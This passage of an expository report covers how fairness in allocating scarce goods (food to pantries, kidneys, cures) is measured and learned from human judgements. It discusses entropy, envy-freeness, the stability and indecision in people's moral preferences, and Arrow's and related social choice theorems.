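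Other versions gave broadly similar results. When a robot served the drinks, 63 per cent of participants fitted the worst-off goal best. The figure was 48 per cent when participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which, a position close to that of Harsanyi's impartial observer. More people in that version favoured a high total or one very happy guest. None of the versions differed significantly from the others, but each had only about 35 participants, so real differences could have gone undetected.

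The experiment separates evenness from concern for the worst-off better than the ad survey could, because the totals vary. The separation is still imperfect, since a drink that is good for the worse-off guest also tends to be fairly even. Gates and colleagues asked participants which drink they would like to serve. They deliberately avoided the word "fair", which in earlier research tended to bring out ideas of equality and help for the needy. Evenness may therefore predict answers to "which is fairer?" better than answers to "what should be done?", and a developer has to decide which kind of answer the system should learn.

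Some people seem to value evenness enough to give up a gain for everyone. Herreiner and Puppe (2007) used a questionnaire to test several principles of fairness against one another. Gates and colleagues report that in one problem, respondents gave three people goods worth exactly 45 to each, although another division would have given them 48, 60 and 52. In a second problem, respondents withheld the last item, leaving two people with 49 and 48 when they could have had 49 and 53. Gates and colleagues suspect that the first result is partly due to hard arithmetic, because respondents had to add up the values of four items for three people. In the second, respondents may also have cared about how many items each person got.

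### Envy and a guaranteed share

An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Suppose one pantry gets six boxes of bread and another gets six boxes of pumpkins, and both would prefer the bread. Each has the same number of boxes, but the pantry with the pumpkins envies the one with the bread. An uneven split can be envy-free. A pantry whose clients have nowhere to cook may prefer its four boxes of bread to another pantry's eight boxes of dried beans, while the other pantry prefers the beans.

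A guaranteed fair share is a different standard, under which each of n claimants should get at least 1/n of the whole, as valued by that claimant. Entropy is a poor guide to whether an allocation meets this standard when there are many claimants. If 99 of 100 charities divide the food equally and the last gets nothing, entropy is still 99.8 per cent of its maximum (4.595 out of 4.605). Most people would presumably consider the last charity's complaint more serious than a 0.2 per cent drop suggests.

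An allocation can also meet one of the two standards and fail the other. One of three pantries might value its own share at a third of the total, the second pantry's at a half and the third's at a sixth. It has its fair share but still envies the second pantry. Whether it has a legitimate complaint depends on whether justice is about how people fare compared with others or about whether each person gets what they are due, which cannot be determined from the goods and the valuations.

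### What happened before

Evenness has to be measured over some period, and the formula for it does not specify which. If a food service has one van-load to give each week and two pantries take turns receiving it, each week's allocation has an entropy of zero, but the split over two weeks is perfectly even. An even split today may also be unfair to a pantry that has missed the last five deliveries.

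People seem to judge fairness over a series of decisions. Gates and colleagues had 24 further participants serve two drinks in a row to the same guests, and another 21 serve three. When the researchers added up each guest's enjoyment across all the drinks, helping the worse-off guest best described 87 per cent of participants in the two-drink version and 71 per cent in the three-drink version. It described their individual choices less well, at 58 per cent for the first of two drinks and 46 per cent for the second. This suggests that people will accept a lopsided decision if a later one makes up for it.

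Chen, Williams and colleagues, in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, tried to learn how priorities change as a scarce good is handed out. They asked 33 online workers to imagine a deadly epidemic with a limited supply of a cure. Officials would give the cure to one group in each phase, choosing from the elderly, the medically vulnerable, caregivers, essential workers, military personnel and people who had followed public health advice. Each participant answered 20 questions. Each question showed two possible programmes with their projected effects, including deaths, and asked which was morally more acceptable. Chen and colleagues assumed that a person values a situation by the formula

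R = Σ_i w_i min(x_i, c_i)

where x_i is the proportion of group i that has had the cure, w_i is the weight the person gives that group, and c_i is the level at which the group has had enough. Suppose someone gives caregivers a weight of 3 up to a level of 40 per cent, and the elderly a weight of 2 up to 80 per cent. At first, curing another tenth of the caregivers adds 0.3 and curing another tenth of the elderly adds 0.2, so caregivers come first. Once 40 per cent of caregivers have had the cure, further doses for them add nothing and the elderly take priority.

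On average, participants put caregivers first while few people had been cured, but later the elderly and those who had followed health advice became more important. Chen and colleagues found the fitted preferences consistent with the reasons participants wrote down. But the sample is too small to establish statistical significance, and part of the pattern comes from the formula. With positive weights, the value of each further cure in a group can only stay level or fall, so the model could not represent a group's claim growing stronger as more of its members were cured. The questions also changed the number of people still at risk along with the number already cured, so participants may have responded to present need as much as to past allocations.

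Participants differed sharply in ways the average does not show. One approved of a programme because it cured many elderly and medically vulnerable people. Another did not want to give a scarce medicine to a group with "the shorter lifespan ahead of them". Chen and colleagues say they do not endorse averaging as a way to combine such views.

### How the decision is made, and who judges it

Two processes can produce the same allocation and still differ in fairness. If a single pallet of food goes to one of two pantries, it matters whether the dispatcher tossed a coin or picked a friend, but the final allocation has an entropy of zero either way. A developer can instead measure how evenly the *chances* are spread, as the auction designers did, but then a coin toss and a dispatcher who takes bribes from both pantries and favours each half the time both get the maximum score of 0.693.

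Some objections concern the decision-maker. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald note the argument that using AI for some kinds of decisions makes the process inherently unfair. If so, no improvement in the allocation will answer the objection.

How people judge an allocation may also depend on their own place in it. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) studied a virtual bakery in which a simulated robot gave two workers either easy or difficult cookies to decorate. Each participant worked with a program that they believed was a human partner. One version of the robot aimed only at high output. The other aimed at fairness, defined as balancing how well the two workers' tasks suited their skills and tastes. By that formula, its allocations deserved a 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. The six participants rated its overall fairness at 3.33 on average,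 only a little above the 2.67 they gave the robot that aimed at output.

The most capable workers wanted more of the tasks they were best at, and the formula gave them fewer. In an earlier study, people who judged from outside the team, as a supervisor might, had agreed with equalising capability. Chang and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the point of view. They then tried a measure from the psychologist J. Stacy Adams's theory of equity, which compares what each person gets out of the work with what they put in:

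unfairness = | outcomes_1 / inputs_1 − outcomes_2 / inputs_2 |

Outcomes here are how much a worker likes their tasks, and inputs are the worker's skills. If one worker has twice the skill of the other, equal enjoyment is unfair by this measure, and the more skilled worker should enjoy their tasks twice as much. Seven new participants gave a robot that combined this measure with efficiency 5.00 for overall fairness, compared with 4.86 for the robot that aimed only at output.

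These studies are far too small to show that the new measure is better. Everyone also met the output-only robot first, and nobody judged the same allocation from both points of view. An experiment by Claure and colleagues, which Chang and colleagues describe, is a clearer sign that position matters. When the weaker player in a team got at most 25 per cent of the turns, strong players thought the allocation fair and weak players thought it unfair. At 33 per cent, both thought it fair. Both groups were judging the same split, so a measure computed from the split cannot match both groups' answers in the first case. Some of those answers may reflect a wish for more turns rather than a judgement about fairness, but the ratings do not show which.

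### How far evenness gets

The best evidence for entropy comes from a computer game. In *Validating Generic Metrics of Fairness in Game-based Resource Allocation Scenarios*, Grappiolo, Martínez and Yannakakis recorded 24 short videos in which one character, the provider, handed out resources to between two and five others, who belonged to a red group or a blue group. Each receiver had a yellow hat that grew more solid as the receiver became more satisfied and faded over time. They collected 240 comparisons from 141 people, who watched pairs of videos and said in which one the provider had behaved more fairly. People picked one video in 147 comparisons, called the two equally fair in 30, and called both unfair in 63.

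| Method | Clear preferences matched, out of 147 |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 107 |
| Gini coefficient | 113 |
| Normalised entropy | 114 |
| Jain index | 114 |
| Measure based on groups and timing | 116 |
| Learned classifier, best version | 120 |

Normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum, matched 78 per cent of the clear preferences. Grappiolo and colleagues judge it and the Jain index the most expressive and general of the measures they tried. Their own measure, which tracks the gap between the red and blue groups after every delivery, did only slightly better overall. It did much better in the videos with three receivers (35 matches out of 41, against 29) and slightly worse in those with five. The learned classifier reached 81.86 per cent in the best of ten runs, which averaged 79.33 per cent. The researchers chose its inputs by how well they predicted these same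 answers. The inputs include details such as the blue group's satisfaction after the third delivery, so the classifier would be hard to use anywhere else.

This result supports using entropy, and it comes from a richer setting than percentages for two unnamed groups. But it depends on what Grappiolo and colleagues measured, which was the entropy of the receivers' final *satisfaction*. The receivers started out unequal, at 0.1 and 0.5 in the two-receiver videos. A provider who gave both the same amount would have left them unequal, and one who gave more to the worse-off receiver would have scored higher, so the measure already took account of need. The study did not test the entropy of the resources handed out, which is closer to what Peri and colleagues computed for ads. No receiver had earned a larger share either, so desert could not conflict with evenness.

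A developer can also use evenness to judge which of two allocations is better, but not whether either is acceptable. People called both videos unfair in about a quarter of all comparisons, and the calculation of matches leaves those comparisons out.

### Incomplete measures and real disagreement

A measure can fail to match people's judgements because it leaves out something they all want. If everyone agrees that larger pantries need more food, a developer can fix the measure by counting each pantry's clients. If everyone wants past deliveries to count, the developer can add them up over a month. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) presents one tool for this kind of work, a framework called Tiles, whose components a developer can connect to build and compare definitions of fairness, such as equality and equity.

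Alternatively, people may want different things. Almås and colleagues find substantial support in many countries for three views of inequality. In their simplest form, an egalitarian would always divide the six dollars equally, a libertarian would leave them where they are, and a meritocrat would accept inequality that comes from merit but undo inequality that comes from luck.

| Why one worker got $6 and the other $0 | Egalitarian | Meritocrat | Libertarian |
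|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Divide equally | Divide equally | Leave as it is |
| Better performance | Divide equally | Leave as it is | Leave as it is |

Entropy matches the egalitarian's answer in both rows. A developer can match the meritocrat's answer instead by adding the cause of the inequality to the formula, but that would be a complete fix only if everyone were a meritocrat. In each row, people want different answers to the same case, and an allocation rule can return only one. They agree on the facts, so adding more facts about the workers will not resolve their disagreement.

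The 60-country experiment shows that this kind of disagreement is common. The spectators knew what caused the inequality, yet the variation between countries largely reflected disagreement over whether inequality due to luck is fair. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that Norway and China were at opposite ends of the range. Views also differ within countries. *Attitudes to inequality* (2022), by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, reports that richer people in richer countries are more meritocratic.

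A developer can write all three views into one formula and give each a weight. Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, take a similar approach with a tool that predicts whether a surgeon will accept a donated kidney. They assume that each member of the public weights several fairness measures differently, then fit a single set of weights to the answers of 75 people. A combined formula can represent everyone's concerns, but an egalitarian and a libertarian would choose different weights, and the developer would need a reason from outside the formula to prefer one set to the other.

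## How much of the disagreement is real and how much is noise?

An egalitarian and a libertarian disagree because they hold different principles. Other disagreements arise because people misread a question or find the choice between two patients so close that they would answer differently tomorrow. Pooling answers cancels out much of this random error, but not settled disagreement. If 40 people in every 100 firmly believe that the patient who has waited longest should get the kidney, collecting ten thousand more answers will give a developer a more precise estimate of that share, but a system that follows the majority will still overrule them.

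### Asking the same person twice

A 60/40 split between patients A and B, like the 75 votes for the near pantry in the food example, could come from two kinds of group. In a wavering group, everyone is unsure and chooses A six times in ten. In a divided group, 60 people in every 100 always choose A and the other 40 always choose B.

A repeat of the question shows the difference. In the divided group, everyone gives the same answer again. In the wavering group, the chance that a person gives the same answer twice is

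0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Most real groups presumably fall somewhere in between. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a simple subtraction gives the part of the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people:

settled part = (how often two different people disagree) − (how often one person gives two different answers)

In both groups, two different people disagree 48 per cent of the time. In the wavering group, one person asked twice also gives different answers 48 per cent of the time, so none of the disagreement comes from settled differences between people. In the divided group, nobody ever changes their answer, so all of it does.

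Saravanan and colleagues also prove that no analysis of single, anonymous, forced answers can separate the two groups, however many people take part. The noise that Peri and colleagues estimated in their advertising survey may therefore include some settled disagreement. The subtraction works only if each person's underlying view stays the same and the first answer does not influence the second. Disagreement will look more settled than it is if people remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, and less settled than it is if they change their minds.

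Asking each person a second, different question can show how much people disagree. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person scores options with a preference vector. With one comparison per person, a developer can work out the average vector but not how much people's vectors vary. With two, the developer can recover the whole distribution of vectors.

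One question per person is too few. In one imaginary town, half the people favour small pantries, half favour large ones, and nobody cares about anything else. In a second town, half favour new pantries and half favour old ones. Any two pantries that differ in both size and age will split both towns 50/50, so a developer can't tell from one answer per person what people disagree about. With two questions each, the pattern is obvious, because in the first town everyone who picks the smaller pantry once picks the smaller one again.

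These results depend on strong conditions. People must judge options by adding up their weighted features, and the developer must be able to find a pair of options that tests any combination of features. Under those conditions, even one question can be enough if people also report whether their preference is strong.

The spread of views matters to anyone who cares about inequality. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with an option worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, and each would win half the votes. A developer who asks each person one question would see the same even split if everyone were indifferent, so they could not tell that one of the options leaves half the people worse off.

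Two answers per person are still too few for some purposes. Suppose ten people would benefit greatly from option A and choose it 98 per cent of the time, while 90 people slightly prefer B and choose A 43 per cent of the time. A gets only 48 per cent of the votes. In the Bradley-Terry model, the strength of a preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two options' scores. On that scale, choosing A gains the ten people 4 each and loses the other 90 people 0.3 each, for a total gain of 40 and a total loss of 27. A developer can discover this only by estimating how strongly each person feels, which takes repeated answers from the same person.

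Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, find that the number of repeats needed to rank options by average benefit grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit between any two options. Halving the gap therefore adds a roughly constant number of repeats, which is manageable, but existing datasets rarely include the repeats needed. They note that an early release from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

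### The same kidney choices over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people the same moral questions. Participants read descriptions of two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions swapped and their features reordered at random so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

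In the larger study, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity. The six repeated pairs appeared twice per session, so a participant who finished the study judged each one 20 times. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's own more common choice, which can never be less than 50 per cent. For three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, stability was at least 99 per cent. The other three pairs divided people:

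| Split of all answers | Observed stability | Stability expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 72/28 | 88% | 72% |
| 63/37 | 86% | 64% |
| 53/47 | 86% | 59% |

The last column (calculated here) shows what would happen if everyone were equally unsure. In the 53/47 case, each person would choose the more popular patient with probability 0.53 each time. Over 20 answers, chance alone would give most people a slight favourite, which would account for about 59 per cent of their answers. The observed figure is much higher, at 86 per cent, so most participants had a view and usually stuck to it.

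They did not always return to it, though. The averages and standard deviations for the 53/47 pair imply that one person gave two different answers about 20 per cent of the time, while two different people disagreed about 50 per cent of the time. By the subtraction above, about 30 of those 50 points, or three fifths, are settled disagreement. For the other two pairs, the settled part is a little over half. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they rule out the possibility that the split is all noise or all principle.

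Removing the noise would hardly reduce the disagreement. If supporters of both patients changed their answers equally often, and the developer counted each person's usual choice once, a 53/47 split would become about 54/46. Pooling more answers would show more reliably which patient the majority favored, but almost half the people would still favor the other.

The noise seems to come mostly from decisions people found hard, rather than from carelessness. After each choice, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back, which they did in under 2 per cent of trials. For the 53/47 pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. People also changed their answers more often when their own weights put the two patients close together. These hard decisions are the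 ones where a developer most needs to know what people think.

The smaller study gave similar results, although only one of its pairs really divided people, with a 59/41 split and 90 per cent stability. All the participants were online workers with nothing at stake, and those who dropped out early might have been less consistent than those who stayed. Doctors or patients might be either more or less stable.

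### When a person's model changes

Allocation systems usually act on a model fitted to someone's answers, so Boerstler and colleagues also checked whether the models were stable. They trained a separate model on each session and compared predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of pairs on average, compared with 73 per cent for models of two different people.

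On these figures, people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, partly because a model trained on 60 answers is imprecise even if the person is perfectly consistent. When the researchers simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without error, models from different sessions agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs, compared with 80 per cent for real participants. So about half of the disagreement between a real person's models would have appeared even if that person had been perfectly consistent. The comparison with strangers is also uneven, because it used models trained on all of a person's sessions, which are more precise. The gap between 80 and 89 per cent is better evidence that people's answers followed somewhat different patterns on different days.

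Some of those differences may be changes of mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the experiment and analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less, which simple noise would not explain.

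The participants with the most stable answers gradually relied on fewer features. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case a developer should probably prefer their early answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not show which explanation is right. The choice of answers also affects how well the system represents each person. Models trained on individual participants had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both respects.

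### What people say about their choices

Some apparent noise arises because the model fails to represent how a person thinks. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public as they decided who should get a kidney. Everyone judged two pairs of patients taken from the earlier stability research, and again people split, 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other.

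Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that did not give every additional unit of a feature the same weight. For example, one gave priority to patients with children but did not distinguish between one child and two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". A standard linear model gives each child the same weight, so if it were fitted to this participant's answers, it would make the first child count too little and the second too much. A developer who looked only at the model's errors could easily mistake a consistent principle for random variation.

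Other participants gave a feature more or less weight depending on the rest of the case. One paid more attention to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. Another ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because the difference in expected years of life was larger. More flexible models can capture such rules, but they need more answers from each person and are often harder to interpret.

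A model that predicts every answer correctly may still miss the reasons behind the answers. Most participants thought time on the waiting list was important. Some saw it as a sign of urgent need, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others thought people should be served in order. They would all favour the patient who had waited longer if nothing else differed, but they might disagree about someone who had waited for years in fairly good health. A developer could then mistake agreement on the survey questions for agreement on a principle.

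Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the conversation. One began to count patients' ability to work as a sign of their quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six said they were unsure about their decisions, and some wanted more information about the patients. Someone who fills in the missing facts differently on different days will give inconsistent answers while applying the same principle.

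Keswani and colleagues interviewed only 20 people, and the reasons people give aloud may not be the real reasons for their decisions. The interviews may also have caused some of the changes of opinion by making people reflect. This does not make the changed opinions less genuine, and a developer might reasonably trust an opinion more after someone has had to defend it.

### Undecided people

Every answer so far has been a vote for one patient or the other, but some people have no preference or would rather not choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens to these people when a survey forces a choice. They gave 15 kidney decisions to two groups. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient. The other 62 people could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 30 per cent of their answers.

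Roughly seven in ten of the undecided answers would have gone to the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose, assuming that those who were forced to choose and those who could stay undecided were otherwise alike. The more popular patients received 83 per cent of the forced votes. They would have received about 77 per cent if undecided people picked at random, as developers often assume.

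The effect can be much larger in a single case. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when they had that option. A system trained on the forced answers would learn a strong rule against people who drink slightly more, although most participants would have given both patients the same chance.

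Repeating the question would not reveal this problem, because a person who would rather flip a coin may still pick the lighter drinker every time they have to choose, and so seem to have a firm preference. Saravanan and colleagues assume in their proofs that undecided people choose at random, and acknowledge that forced answers are even harder to interpret otherwise. Their solution is to let people decline to choose, which measures indecision directly. A developer who also repeats questions can estimate how much of a split comes from indecision and how much from settled disagreement.

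People also have different reasons for being undecided. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to the answers of 106 participants who had used the coin at least once in a second study. For 27 per cent of them, the best model was one in which people flip a coin when the patients seem about equally deserving. For 21 per cent, it was one in which they flip when both patients have a strong claim. No single model fitted most people. Earlier research in psychology suggests a further reason, which is that people do not want to "play god" and would prefer someone or something else to take responsibility. (Language models rarely choose the coin at all, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025).)

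The system's response should depend on the reason. Someone who lacks information may want to hear more about the patients, and someone who wants to avoid responsibility may be content to let a doctor decide. But someone who thinks the two claims are equal may be judging that fairness requires giving both patients the same chance.

If someone thinks a coin toss should decide between two patients, it is difficult to represent that judgement as a vote for either one. In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, 16 people must choose between X and Y, and X wins by 10 votes to 6. When the same people are allowed to say they are undecided, 4 choose X, 5 choose Y and 7 are undecided. If each undecided person counts as half a vote for each side, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5. Yet if those seven people want a coin toss, it is the most popular of the three options, and neither the forced choice nor the half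 votes would lead to one.

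## What does social choice theory rule out, and what does it allow?

Even if everyone has a firm view and reports it honestly, the winning policy can depend on the rule used to combine their views. Suppose a food service asks 100 people to rank three policies. E gives every pantry an equal share, N serves the neediest pantries first, and S sends each donation by the shortest route.

| People | First | Second | Third |
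|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | E | N | S |
| 35 | S | N | E |
| 25 | N | S | E |

E has the most first choices, so it wins a simple count. A runoff removes the policy with the fewest first choices, which is N. The 25 people who ranked N first prefer S to E, so S then wins by 60 votes to 40. N wins under the Borda rule, which gives a policy one point for each rival that a person ranks below it. N gets 40 + 35 + (2 × 25) = 125 points, S gets 95 and E gets 80. N also wins head to head, by 60 to 40 against E and by 65 to 35 against S.

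The same preferences produce different results in these counts because the rules reward different things. E has the largest group of keen supporters, but the other 60 people all rank it last. N is the favourite of only a quarter, but nobody ranks it last. A developer who promises that a system will do "what people want" has not specified which of the three policies it will follow.

The head-to-head votes look like a good argument for N, since a majority would replace either of the other policies with it. But the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, found in 1785 that there may be no such winner. Suppose the 100 people hold these views instead:

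| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | E | N | S |
| 35 | N | S | E |
| 25 | S | E | N |

Now 65 people prefer E to N, 75 prefer N to S, and 60 prefer S to E. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle. Whichever policy the service adopts, at least 60 people prefer the same alternative to it. Holding two votes in a row doesn't help, because whoever sets the order can choose the winner. If E faces N first, E wins and then loses to S. If N faces S first, N wins and then loses to E.

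### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Condorcet and others had studied voting rules one at a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow instead listed conditions that a rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them all. In their modern form there are five:

- The rule gives a result whatever rankings people hold.
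- The result is a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group's ranking does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference the group's ranking always follows.

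Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. In *Dictatorial profiles*, Bonifacio (2026) attributes the theorem's force to how reasonable these incompatible conditions are.

Head-to-head majority voting breaks the second condition, as the cycle shows, and the Borda rule breaks the fourth. In the cyclic vote, N wins under Borda with 110 points to E's 105. If six of the 40 people who rank E, N, S move S up to second place, N drops to 104 points and E wins, even though nobody has changed the order in which they rank E and N.

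D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, gives a short proof by finding a cycle for every rule except dictatorship. The proof assumes that nobody's ranking contains ties. Independence requires a rule to settle each pair of options using only who prefers which. A set of people is *decisive* for a pair of options if their preference prevails when everyone else has the opposite one. D'Antoni shows that, given unanimity and the ban on cycles, a set that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. If a set is not decisive, the people outside it are, since one side has to prevail.

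Now take the smallest decisive set, and suppose it has at least two members. Divide it into two parts, the reds and the blues. Neither part is decisive alone, so the group of everyone except the reds is decisive, and so is the group of everyone except the blues. Let the reds rank the policies S, E, N, the blues E, N, S, and everyone else N, S, E. The reds and blues together put E above N, everyone except the reds puts N above S, and everyone except the blues puts S above E. Since all three groups are decisive, the result is a cycle, produced by the same three rankings as in the food vote.

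The smallest decisive set must therefore be a single person. Suppose there were another decisive set without that person. Let the person rank the policies S, E, N, let the other set rank them N, S, E, and let everyone else rank them S, N, E. The collective ranking must then put E above N because the person is decisive, N above S because the other set is decisive, and S above E because everyone agrees on it, which is a cycle again. So every decisive set includes that person, whose preferences always prevail.

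For three people and three options, D'Antoni counts more than 10^168 possible ways to turn people's rankings into a group ranking. Requiring unanimity and independence leaves eight candidates to check. Three are dictatorships, and each of the other five, including majority rule, produces a cycle for some combination of rankings.

### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem shows that no acceptable rule works for *every* set of rankings people might hold. Individual votes can still produce a consistent ranking, as in the first food vote, where head-to-head majorities rank the policies N, S, E. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, where a cycle is impossible and majority rule meets all the conditions.

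The political scientist William Riker's conclusion from the theorem, that government by the will of the people is incoherent, follows only if a good rule must meet all five conditions. Independence is hard to defend when the subject is fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Whether either envies the other depends on whether they would prefer the other's basket. But under independence, a rule can't take those preferences about swapping into account when comparing this division with another, such as one in which Bob gives Ann an apple and an orange. A rule that favours envy-free divisions therefore has to break independence. Since people may reasonably want a division without envy, a developer has a good reason to drop this condition.

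### Insincere votes

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved a related result about rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, then either one person's favourite always wins or someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

The runoff in the first food vote shows how. S won, which was the worst outcome for the 40 people who prefer E. If eight of them had put N first, E would have had 32 first choices, N 33 and S 35. The runoff would have removed E, and N would have beaten S by 65 to 35. By misreporting their first choice, those eight people would have got all of E's supporters their second choice instead of their last.

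Voters can manipulate the Borda rule in a different way. In the cyclic vote, E's supporters can help E by falsely ranking N last. If ten of them do this, E wins with 105 points, ahead of N with 100 and S with 95. If all 40 do it, S wins with 125 points, which is the result they least want. Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied to critics of this weakness that his scheme was for honest people.

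It is hard to expect honest answers from respondents who are also claimants. A pantry manager who is asked who should get food has a reason to exaggerate the importance of whatever her pantry has most of. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less opportunity to manipulate a vote if they do not know how others will vote or which rule will count the votes, but that a designer often cannot guarantee this.

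Some rules resist manipulation in special cases. Conitzer and colleagues describe three evaluators who rate a chatbot's answer. Two rate it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. If the system takes the average, an honest report gives 5, but the third evaluator can bring this down to 4 by reporting 0. If it takes the median, the result is 6 whether or not the third evaluator exaggerates. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies when people can rank the possible results in any order. Here the ratings lie on a single line, and each evaluator wants a result as close as possible to their own rating.

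### Disagreement along one line

The same restriction removes the cycles. Views are *single-peaked* if the options can be ordered so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold, and Baby wants it warm but would take hot over cold. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of people have single-peaked views, head-to-head majorities always give a ranking. The median person's favourite ranks first, which here is Baby's warm porridge.

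With three options, everyone's views are single-peaked exactly when some option is nobody's last choice, because that option can go in the middle. In the first food vote, nobody ranks N last. People might be ordering the policies by how much driving each needs, with equal shares at one end, shortest routes at the other and need first in between. A tie could have spoiled the result, since 100 is an even number of people, but none occurs. In the second vote, every policy is somebody's last choice, so views are not single-peaked.

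Whether views are single-peaked may depend on what a developer asks. Suppose three pantry managers vote on how to divide 12 boxes, and each wants as many as possible. An equal split of four each loses by two votes to one to a split of 6, 6 and 0. That loses to 0, 7 and 5, which loses to 5, 0 and 7, which loses to 6, 6 and 0 again. Any division can be outvoted, because a majority will always support taking two boxes from one pantry and giving one to each of the others. If the managers instead judged how far the service should go to reach poorer areas, their answers could lie on a line. The encyclopedia also cites evidence from 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings views closer to being single-peaked.

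In many allocation problems, however, people's preferences cannot all be placed on a single scale. Patients waiting for a kidney, for example, differ in age, time on the list and number of dependants, and people weight these factors differently.

### Dropping a condition

A designer who cannot rely on single-peaked views might relax the demand for a consistent ranking. The group's strict preferences would still have to be consistent, but its ties would not, so A could tie with B and B with C while A ranks above C. Gibbard showed that the rules this allows are all oligarchies, in which some set of people gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can veto any strict preference of the group. If the set includes everyone, a single objector is enough to leave two options tied, so the system would seldom have a ranking to act on.

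Conitzer and colleagues conclude that independence is the condition to weaken when the only information is people's rankings. Many rules then become available, and they can produce different results. A rule called *ranked pairs* starts from the head-to-head results and, when three options form a cycle, drops the narrowest majority. In the cyclic food vote, that is the 60 to 40 majority for S over E, so the rule ranks the policies E, N, S. The Borda rule puts N first. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which the Borda rule, a runoff and ranked pairs each pick a different winner.

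The Borda rule is also sensitive to near-copies of an option. Suppose that in the cyclic vote the service splits equal shares into two versions, with deliveries on Mondays or on Tuesdays. Everyone ranks the two versions next to each other, with a slight preference for Mondays. The Monday version now gets 205 points, N and S get 145 each, and the Tuesday version gets 105. Listing equal shares twice has moved it from second place to an easy win. Conitzer and colleagues think this matters a great deal for chatbots, since two of the answers being compared may be almost the same.

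### How much people care

Rankings leave out how much each person has at stake. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and someone proposes moving money from Peter to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. Their preferences would be the same if Paul were rich and Peter were poor, so a rule that uses only those preferences has to treat taking from the rich and taking from the poor alike.

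Grades carry a little more information than rankings. Suppose people call each policy excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the system ranks the policies by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, reworded for grades. Changing the grade for S cannot affect the order of E and N. But people must mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their grading standards can differ widely, an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies.

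Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, recounts how utilitarian economists, following Jeremy Bentham, judged policies by adding up everyone's *utility*, a number for how well off a person is or how strongly they prefer something. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins persuaded many economists that such sums have no scientific basis, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". That left economists with each person's ranking of the options, which contains little more information than a vote. According to the Nobel Prize press release on Sen's award, this restriction "precluded saying anything worthwhile about inequality".

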